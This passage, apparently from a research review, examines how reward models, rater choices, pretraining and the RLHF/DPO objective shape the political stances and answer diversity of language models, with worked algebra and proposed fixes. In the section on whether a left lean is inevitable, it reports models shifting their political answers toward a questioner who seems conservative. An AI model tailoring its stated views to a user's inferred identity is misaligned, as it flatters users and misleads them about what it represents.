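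Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that seven open reward models most closely matched the opinions of people in the American South and people with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with a simple left lean. The models scored every answer option to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100% and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked low in similarity. Prompts that asked for a particular group's perspective did not remove the pattern.

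Elle's measure compares whole distributions, so it reflects how spread out the answers are as well as which way they lean. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, its shares will be nearly equal and will best match groups whose members disagree among themselves. This could explain why ideologically extreme groups rank low, even if the reward model has no political preference. Rankings were also less consistent across the seven reward models for education groups (a correlation of 0.42) than for income (0.91) or party (0.83), so the finding about education is one of the less secure ones.

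### Raters and their instructions

Raters follow instructions that can favour a view without mentioning politics. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta told the people who wrote example answers for its chat models to put harmlessness above informativeness and helpfulness wherever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. An annotator who follows this rule has to decide what counts as harm, which is a large part of what people disagree about on abortion or euthanasia.

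In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of raters matters by asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Raters scored the same answer differently about 85% of the time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

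The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models on each group's ratings. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. These effects are real but small, perhaps because people within each group often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

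How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than which raters they asked. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 points for training on the majority rating and 4 points for training only on unanimous cases. Part of this difference may reflect the amount of data, since merging or discarding ratings leaves fewer examples.

Ali and colleagues did not test political stances, but *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) comes closer. It describes models that classify comments on LGBTQ+ news, fine-tuned separately on labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The models agreed with one another more than the raters did, but their output still reflected the raters' party differences. Such a classifier does much the same job as a reward model, so raters' politics can evidently influence scores when the material is political.

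#### Can neutral comparisons transmit politics?

It is much less clear that raters' politics can influence a model through comparisons of answers about recipes or spreadsheets. Ali and colleagues found that differences between rater groups did not carry over even between the two qualities they trained, toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity from those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings of toxicity did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

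In experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, apparently neutral data did transmit leanings, but another language model had written the training text. A human rater only chooses between two answers that the rater did not write, which provides at most one bit of information per comparison. For raters' politics to influence the model through neutral subjects, liberal and conservative raters would have to make consistently different choices on those subjects, and the model would have to associate those choices with political opinions. Groups may well prefer different styles, but there is no good evidence so far that such differences are large enough to change a model's stances.

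### Preference data about facts alone

If raters' opinions were the whole explanation, a reward model trained on comparisons without opinions should have no political lean. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models from Pythia base models of three sizes, using four datasets that paired true statements with false ones. The datasets covered tricky general-knowledge questions, facts from Wikipedia, school science and simple facts generated by language models. Before training, the researchers removed the examples that touched on politics, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others.

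In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still gave left-leaning statements a higher average score. The researchers suspected that a shared style might explain this, for example if false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negations. They tested this by training a simple model that uses only short word sequences. It reproduced the lean on the generated facts but showed no clear relation to the results on the other three datasets, so the cause remains unknown.

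Pythia's training text is one possible explanation for the left lean. Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in a sample of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. A model trained on many left-leaning claims stated as fact might score such claims as more like true statements. This is a guess, though. The correlation between the Pile's stances and those of a larger Pythia model was 0.66 over eight policy issues and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers.

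### The pretrained model underneath

A reward model is an altered language model, so it starts out with the original model's associations. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for these associations in ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers exactly, without sampling.

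To interpret the rankings, they used word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Across 27 positive wordings of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed across 27 negative wordings, which asked for the worst thing. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

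The same difference appeared in the language models that the reward models were built on, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers also scored each token by taking the Llama model's log-probability minus the Gemma model's and multiplying the result by the average of the two probabilities, so that tokens neither model was likely to write did not dominate. A word with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 50% in Llama would score 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

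Differences in developers' preference data could have caused the gap in these comparisons, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then stabilised without closing. With a second dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after the same amount of training.

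The retraining began from instruction-tuned models, so some of the inherited difference may come from earlier fine-tuning by Meta and Google, but the matching result in the untuned models makes base training the more likely origin. Agency and communion also aren't political stances, so a high score for "freedom" isn't evidence of a pro-euthanasia lean. Still, the experiment shows that training on identical comparisons can produce reward models with different values. It also means that the KL penalty offers less protection than it appears to, because it keeps a language model close to its starting point, and a reward model built from the same family may favour that starting point too.

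### Political lean before and after tuning

Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most of the models scored left of centre on nearly all the tests. The exception was the Nolan Test, where most scored as centrist.

The five base models scored near the centre, but Rozado warned that their answers were often incoherent. He found that 42% of them were invalid, compared with 11% for the chat models. When he checked the automated readings of the answers by hand, he agreed with 56% of those for the base models and 93% of those for the chat models. A base model could therefore have a political lean that shows only after fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions, even if the fine-tuning data is politically neutral.

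*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) added three measures based on longer text: the use of phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, the politics of the models' policy recommendations, and the sentiment of what they wrote about 290 public figures. Base models leaned mildly left on all three and scored at the centre only on the political tests. Every base model was still closer to neutral overall than the least left-leaning chat model. Incoherent text may also have weakened these measures.

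Other studies also find that tuned models lean further left than their base versions. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 responses from 11 models to 89 political statements in 30 wordings. The instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left, while the estimates for base models were near zero and uncertain.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the size of the change with political differences between people. They gave base and tuned versions of three models the policy questions from two large American surveys, then placed the answers on a scale representing the main dimension along which the human respondents differed. In 2022, strong Democrats averaged about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.

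| Model | Leftward shift, 2022 survey | Leftward shift, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

All three tuned versions ended up near the average strong Democrat. Llama moved least because its base version already leaned left on the 2022 questions. When the researchers reversed the order of "Support" and "Oppose", these base models mostly kept their answers, so they weren't habitually choosing the first option. They may still have tended to answer "Support" whatever the proposal, which would also produce a score near the centre if the survey mixes liberal and conservative proposals.

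Forced-choice tests also cannot measure a shift toward neutral answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) allowed neutral answers when it compared base and tuned models in three families. The share of neutral answers rose with tuning from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen. A tuned model can therefore take sides less often but lean further left when it does.

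Researchers disagree more about where base models start. According to Fulay and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models leaned right and moved left with fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues tested Olmo 3 after each training stage and found that the base version already took the same side as the tuned versions, but less strongly. These findings suggest that tuning usually moves models to the left or strengthens an existing left lean, though the starting point varies by model and is hard to measure. The other studies compare only base and chat versions, so they can't separate the effect of preference fine-tuning from that of SFT.

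#### Stronger views after RLHF

The best-known claim about RLHF specifically is that it makes models express stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration (Perez and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*). Perez and colleagues scored choices between fixed answers, so "stronger" means that a model picks one side more reliably, not necessarily that its views are firmer. Stronger also doesn't always mean further left, and Fulay and colleagues cite the same work for right-leaning answers on some topics.

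Aldahoul and colleagues found something similar in newer models. The base models they tested gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers across the survey, while the tuned versions answered about as consistently as strongly partisan voters.

Tracing such views to particular preference data has proved harder. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between the political leanings of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and the stances on 32 Supreme Court cases in its fine-tuning data. However, it found relevant documents for only 15 of the cases in the instruction data and 10 in the preference data, so it could easily have missed a correlation.

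### Is a left lean inevitable?

More recent models still lean left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found this lean in all six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although their answers moved right when the questioner seemed to be a conservative Republican. Hagendorff argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) that developers can't remove the lean without giving up on alignment.

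Hagendorff starts from the usual aim of making assistants helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of progressive ethics. Honesty means following the best available evidence, which Hagendorff says the far right more often rejects, for example on climate change and vaccines. He argues that a harmless and honest model will therefore tend to side with the left, and that researchers who treat this lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment. He also rejects neutrality as an alternative because he thinks it implies moral relativism or indifference to harm.

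Hagendorff's argument makes a left lean likely under developers' current aims, but it doesn't show that the lean is inevitable. He notes that conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that developers' stated aims omit these values, but developers could add them. Aiming to avoid harm also doesn't settle a contested question by itself. Many opponents of abortion and euthanasia object because they believe somebody is harmed, so a model's stance depends on whose harm the developer or rater counts.

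The argument from honesty is strongest where one side denies an established fact. It is weaker on questions of value, and the evidence Hagendorff cites for it is mixed. Fulay and colleagues' reward models, which were trained for truthfulness, scored left-leaning statements higher overall but right-leaning statements higher on taxation and the death penalty. Hagendorff also assumes that the left lean appears after base training, citing a 2024 study by Rozado, who considered his own base-model results inconclusive. If base models already lean mildly left, the aims of alignment can't be the whole cause.

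Some models don't lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play scenarios from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, but xAI's Grok averaged −8, not significantly different from zero. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used DPO on right-leaning preference data to move Llama 3 8B to the right. Hagendorff could answer that such models are less well aligned, which a political test can't disprove. A better test would compare the honesty and harmlessness of models with different political leanings, using a definition of harm that people on the left and right both accept.

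Rozado recommends that AI systems put factual accuracy first and stay neutral on most lawful questions of value. This separates questions of fact from questions of value, which Hagendorff's objection to neutrality treats as one. A model can say that human activity is warming the climate without saying how high a carbon tax should be. Ordinary training can move a model at least some way in that direction, as SFT on WildChat did in experiments by Bhatia and colleagues.

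## Why optimising a reward amplifies majority preferences

A language model can learn to take one stance almost every time even when the reward model it trains on scores that stance only slightly above another. This happens because of the objective that RLHF and DPO share. The algebra of that objective also shows why a nearly even split among raters changes stances only modestly at common settings, and how a strong tendency in the starting model can persist even when most raters dislike it.

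### From comparisons to odds

The usual formula linking reward scores to raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

p = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

The odds that a rater prefers A, p/(1 − p), equal the exponential of the gap between the two scores, so the gap is the natural logarithm of those odds. If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and A scores 1.39 points more than B.

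RLHF then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − beta × KL

Here KL is the average, over the answers the model writes, of ln(new probability / reference probability). The reference is usually the SFT model. For any prompt, the best possible model gives each answer the probability

reference probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, call these probabilities the target. Substituting them into the objective turns it into beta × ln Z, minus beta times the KL divergence between the model and the target. Z does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero when the model equals the target and positive otherwise. The target is therefore the optimum.

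For two answers, Z cancels and the exponential of the score gap becomes the raters' odds:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/beta)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent rule for both RLHF and DPO. Training shifts probability towards A until the penalty offsets A's advantage in reward. When beta is 0.1, a reward gap of 1.39 points shifts the log-odds by 13.9.

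### How much a majority gains

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. These values raise the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the optimal model would give answer A if the reference model gave A and B equally often.

| Raters who prefer A | beta = 1 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
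| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If 80% of raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B, and the model was equally likely to give either before fine-tuning, then with beta (the weight on the KL penalty) at 0.1, the odds of it giving A rather than B become 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one. A user would almost never see B, even though one rater in five preferred it.

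A 52/48 split at the same beta multiplies the odds by 2.2. This moves a model from 50/50 to about 69/31, and raises a stance that began at 5% to only about 10%. This helps explain why ordinary preference data, with its small value gap, moved stances so little. The size of the shift depends on beta, however, and at a beta of 0.01 the same split multiplies the odds by about 3,000.

The rule also applies to more than two answers if p is the share of people who like an answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If all four answers start out equally likely and beta is 0.1, the optimal model recommends a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

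With no KL penalty, even a 51/49 split in preferences makes the model give the majority answer every time, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows. The paper attributes this loss of minority answers to the KL penalty, but the penalty limits the loss rather than causing it. The difficulty is that one number, beta, controls both how evenly the model spreads its answers and how closely it follows the reference model.

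### When the starting model outweighs the raters

Setting beta to 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, but the reference model favours B by 99 to 1. After training at a beta of 1, the odds of B are 99 × 20/80, or 24.75 to 1, so the model still gives B, the minority answer, about 96% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues show that this bias remains even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model essentially always gives one answer and the trained model does the same, whatever the raters prefer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses the same term for a different effect, in which the majority answer takes over when a model is trained without a KL penalty.

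In the 99-to-1 example, a beta of about 0.23 would give the raters' 80/20 split. But the value that works depends on both the raters' odds and the reference model's, so no single beta can match the raters on every question. Developers have other reasons to keep beta low. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that a high beta holds the model close to the reference model, which is less well aligned with what people want.

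To test whether reference models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompt with two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect length is partly responsible, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token added.

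That makes the finding weaker evidence about stances than it first appears, because a stance covers a vast number of possible texts. A reference model can be thousands of times more likely to write one particular essay for euthanasia than one particular essay against it, and still take each side half the time.

### Where practice departs from the rule

The rule assumes that one set of scores describes all raters, that the reward model learns those scores exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training departs from all three, and not always in the same direction.

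#### One score for people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters disagree in ways that a single set of scores cannot capture, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided the data compares randomly chosen pairs. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives.

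The Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. Suppose raters compare three answers about euthanasia: a supportive one, an opposing one and a balanced overview. 55% of raters rank the supportive answer first, the overview second and the opposing answer last. The other 45% rank the overview first, the opposing answer second and the supportive answer last. The supportive answer beats each rival 55% of the time. The overview beats the supportive answer only 45% of the time but always beats the opposing answer, so it is the Borda winner, with an average win rate of 72.5% compared with the supportive answer's 55%.

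Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these comparisons puts the survey 0.53 points above the answer in favour. At a beta of 0.1 and with equal starting odds, the optimal model writes the survey about 200 times as often as the answer in favour, even though most raters preferred the latter. Optimisation amplifies the reward model's ranking, which can favour an answer that many people find acceptable over one that a majority likes best.

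Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 55% pretended to like the survey least, its average would fall to 45% and their favourite would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Reading about it takes the majority a little attention and could determine whether other students can afford college, but a comparison records only which answer a student preferred. They prove that no method can always recover average benefit from such data, however much there is.

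#### Imperfect scores and unfinished training

Optimisation also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. At a beta of 0.1, a reward error of half a point multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 150. An answer can therefore dominate because the reward model overrates its style, even if no majority prefers it.

Most training runs, however, probably stop well short of the optimum. In the one-sided dataset that Bhatia and colleagues built, the raters' odds are infinite, so the rule predicts that the model will take the preferred stance every time. Yet DPO often shifted their models only partly towards a rare stance, and PPO hardly moved the WildChat models. Xiao and colleagues note that developers can limit the bias by stopping training early, but this leaves the model partway towards the same biased target.

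DPO further complicates unfinished training because, as Raheja and Pochhi explain, its implicit KL constraint holds only at the optimum. Nothing actively limits how far the model moves from the reference model during training, so DPO's formula for the optimal model may not describe one whose training ended early.

The rule therefore predicts the direction of change more reliably than its size. It does fit the partisan models of Liu, Xu and colleagues, which roughly kept their lean when the DPO data was balanced, which made the raters' odds 1.

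### A preference for familiar text

Optimisation can make a stance more common even if raters have no preference between stances. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters favour typical text, meaning text to which a base model assigns high probability. It cites psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read.

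In their model, the reward is an answer's true usefulness plus a weight, w, times the logarithm of its reference probability. Putting this reward into the RLHF optimum gives

new probability ∝ reference probability^(1 + w/beta) × exp(usefulness / beta)

Among equally useful answers, any positive w shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. On a contested question, this would make the starting model's most common stance even more common. This is one way a mild lean from base training could become a strong one without any political bias among the raters.

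To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated w at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. At a beta of 0.1, a w of 0.57 would raise the reference probabilities to the power of 6.7 and turn a 70/30 split into about 99.7/0.3.

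That calculation probably overstates what the study showed. The study measured typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and helpfulness ratings aren't in the same units as Bradley-Terry scores. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more typical. The data support a positive w, but not a precise exponent.

If raters do have this bias, collecting more comparisons won't correct it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, because the reward accurately records what raters chose.

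Zhang and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no training, which is to ask the model for several answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for a single answer. The probabilities may add little, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. Both requests can reveal stances that the model still represents, but they don't change the stance a user gets by asking an ordinary question.

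### When amplifying the majority helps

Amplification is useful when raters disagree by mistake. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, where raters disagree about 37% of the time and much of the disagreement may be random error. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and each rater independently identifies it three times out of four. Two raters will then disagree on 37.5% of pairs. A model that copied their choices in proportion would give the better answer 75% of the time. With a beta of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the optimal model gives it 99.998% of the time.

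Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters if the disagreement among raters has the same random distribution for every answer and is independent between answers. Raters' random mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but disagreement about euthanasia does not, because the people who value an answer in favour of it are largely the ones who dislike an answer against it.

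The two kinds of disagreement can look identical in the data. Raters would also disagree on 37.5% of pairs if three quarters of them always preferred one stance and the rest always preferred the other. If the comparisons are anonymous, we can't tell this split from a crowd of fallible raters who agree about what is better. Asking the same people repeatedly would help, because random errors would vary between their answers while convictions would mostly stay the same.

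Developers can at least find out where disagreement is concentrated. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tried this on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method can show that something unrecorded divides the raters, but a person still has to decide whether the division reflects mistakes to average out or a difference in values.

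### Proposed repairs

#### Soft Preference Learning

The KL penalty can be split into two parts: a reward for spreading probability widely (entropy) and a penalty for writing answers that the reference model finds improbable (cross-entropy). Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each part its own weight:

average reward + alpha × entropy − beta × cross-entropy

The rule for two answers becomes

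odds after training = (odds before training)^(beta/alpha) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/alpha)

Setting alpha equal to beta gives ordinary RLHF. Setting alpha to 1 and keeping beta at 0.1 preserves an 80/20 split if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If the reference model instead gives the minority answer 99%, the majority answer still gets about 72%, compared with 4% under ordinary RLHF at a beta of 1.

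In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a higher sampling temperature, on all nine combinations of measures. The researchers also had models write 32 answers to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, a political orientation test. With alpha at twice beta, the stances varied more than under DPO and the text stayed coherent. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced a similar spread of stances, but its text was partly gibberish.

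The test did not compare the model's stances with those of any population, so the more varied stances are not necessarily representative. Quality fell as alpha rose, so the researchers recommend a value between beta and 1. With beta at 0.1 and alpha at 0.2, the rule still turns an 80/20 split into about 1,000 to one. Settings that preserve writing quality may therefore leave most of the amplification.

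#### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues derive an objective that makes a model's answers match the split among raters. It maximises average reward plus entropy, with no reference model, which is the same as Soft Preference Learning with alpha at 1 and beta at 0. At the optimum, the model gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward), so if raters split 80/20 between two answers, the model does too.

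Without a reference model, however, nothing keeps the model's text readable. Almost all token strings are meaningless, and the reward model has not learned to score them properly. With OPT-1.3B, the method produced text with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The researchers therefore restricted the entropy reward to answers with a high enough probability under the reference model, and kept an ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

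This conditional version brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences. In the most favourable settings, the gap fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, on a measure where zero is a perfect match. At a beta of 0.1, the Llama gap fell only from 1.53 to 1.33. The researchers measured the match on pairs of generated texts, so the results don't show that the models' stances on contested questions came closer to the raters'.

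Both methods also aim to match what the reward model has learned. If the people who rated its training data were unrepresentative, or if it inherited values from its base model, a perfect match would reproduce those faults at the same strength.

#### Choosing rarer answers to train on

Lanchantin and colleagues change how the preference pairs are chosen but keep the DPO objective. They sample many answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and take the rarest high-scoring answer as preferred and the most common low-scoring one as rejected. When asked to invent a person, models trained this way gave names, birthplaces and jobs that were up to 45.6% more diverse than those from ordinary DPO, without a drop in quality. Applied to contested questions, the method would promote a stance that was rare among the sampled answers if the reward model scored it well enough, regardless of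 how many people held it.

#### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that using a single reward model, as the methods above do, is what fails minorities. They simulated two groups of raters with GPT-4 and trained one reward model on both groups' choices. The model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when that group was outnumbered ten to one.

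Their method learns a separate reward model for each group. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains the reward models on their assigned raters, and repeats. It then trains the language model to maximise

the lowest average reward of any group − beta × KL

In three experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, the researchers compared MaxMin-RLHF with ordinary RLHF on data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. For the smaller groups, the win rate was between 55.6% and 60% with MaxMin-RLHF and between 45% and 46% with ordinary RLHF. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts, but MaxMin-RLHF had the higher win rate for the smaller group in all three experiments.

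The clustering needs several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made them, which many datasets don't provide. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying the types of rater in a population requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise comparisons.

A larger issue for contested questions is that MaxMin-RLHF defines fairness as making the lowest average reward of any group as high as possible. In one experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, so a short positive review satisfied both, but an answer about euthanasia cannot be both for and against it. If two groups hold equally strong, opposite preferences, the lowest average reward is highest when the model takes each side half the time, even if one group is four times as large. If both groups prefer a balanced survey of the two sides to a random choice between them,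 the model should write the survey. MaxMin-RLHF therefore protects a minority from being ignored, but it does not produce distributional pluralism. Developers who adopt it choose to give groups equal weight, and how they divide raters into groups affects the stances the model takes.

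## How alike answers to the same question become

Training a model to raise a reward should make its answers to the same question more alike. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that tuned models vary less than base models, both in the survey options they choose and in their written answers. It is less clear how much their stances converge, because the usual measures of similarity depend heavily on subject matter.

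### Early evidence from opinion surveys

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys into a test called OpinionQA, which includes the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave each option letter, excluding the option to refuse. The options usually form a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so they scored each model by how far its probability would have to move along the scale to match people's answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

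OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberals (0.774) and very conservative people (0.772) about equally well. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, matched both groups less well, and it matched liberals (0.721) better than very conservative people (0.661).

The main reason was that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues then sharpened each group's answers until the most common answer to each question dominated, and found that the model came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. It gave the answers most people in these groups give, and almost never those of the minorities within them.

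AI21's tuned model did not change in this way. It scored between 0.778 and 0.804 across the five ideological groups, compared with 0.780 to 0.810 for j1-grande, which the researchers treated as a base model. AI21 had disclosed too little for them to be sure that j1-grande was untuned.

The researchers also told the models which of 22 groups to imitate when answering 500 contentious questions. Most models then matched the group somewhat better, but they still matched some groups better than others. Because the models answered by choosing option letters, the test can't show whether written answers would be concentrated in the same way.

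Scores of this kind also favour models that spread their probability across the possible answers. Suppose 60% of people approve of a policy and 40% disapprove. A model that always approves scores 0.60, while one that answers at random scores 0.90, even though only the first reflects the majority view. The model ada, the smaller of OpenAI's two base models in the test, matched every ideological group better than any other model did. It was also the only model that did not improve when told which group to imitate. Its high scores may therefore be due more to evenly spread answers than to knowledge of public opinion.

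Sorensen and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two. For base and tuned models, they measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's on 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national surveys. They then shuffled each model's probabilities among the options, which leaves the entropy unchanged but removes any knowledge of which options are popular. The table shows the results for American respondents, with the base model's figure first.

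| Base and tuned model | Entropy | Distance from people | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 1.38, 1.15 | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.45, 0.50 |
| LLaMA, Tulu | 1.38, 0.67 | 0.38, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.20, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.19, 0.51 | 0.37, 0.53 | 0.51, 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.40, 0.81 | 0.36, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.61 |
| GPT-3 | 1.24, 0.76 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.59 |

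The Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99. Answers from every base model were more varied than that, and answers from every tuned model except Alpaca were less varied.

Shuffling moved every model further from people's answers, so all of them had learned something about which options are popular. But the gap between base and tuned models was at least as large after shuffling as before. The tuned models' more concentrated answers are therefore enough to explain why they matched people less well. They seem to have identified the popular options about as well as the base models did, but to have been further off when they were wrong. Sorensen and colleagues interpreted the control more cautiously and called for further investigation.

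The results were less consistent on a personality questionnaire, where the tuned GPT-3 model's answers were closer to people's than the base model's were, and slightly more varied. The researchers advise caution in comparing these two models because OpenAI had not confirmed that one was built from the other.

Alpaca and Tulu show that a model's answers can become more alike without preference data. Both came from the same base model through supervised fine-tuning alone, yet Tulu's entropy fell by about half and Alpaca's by only a sixth.

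### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

The most detailed evidence about individual stages comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a study from April 2026. The researchers tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, story writing and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured semantic variety as the average distance between pairs of answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text.

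The checkpoints belong to three lines that start from the same base model. The Think line learned step-by-step reasoning from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and was trained on about 2.2 million examples that came from a wider range of sources and left out the reasoning. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

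| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

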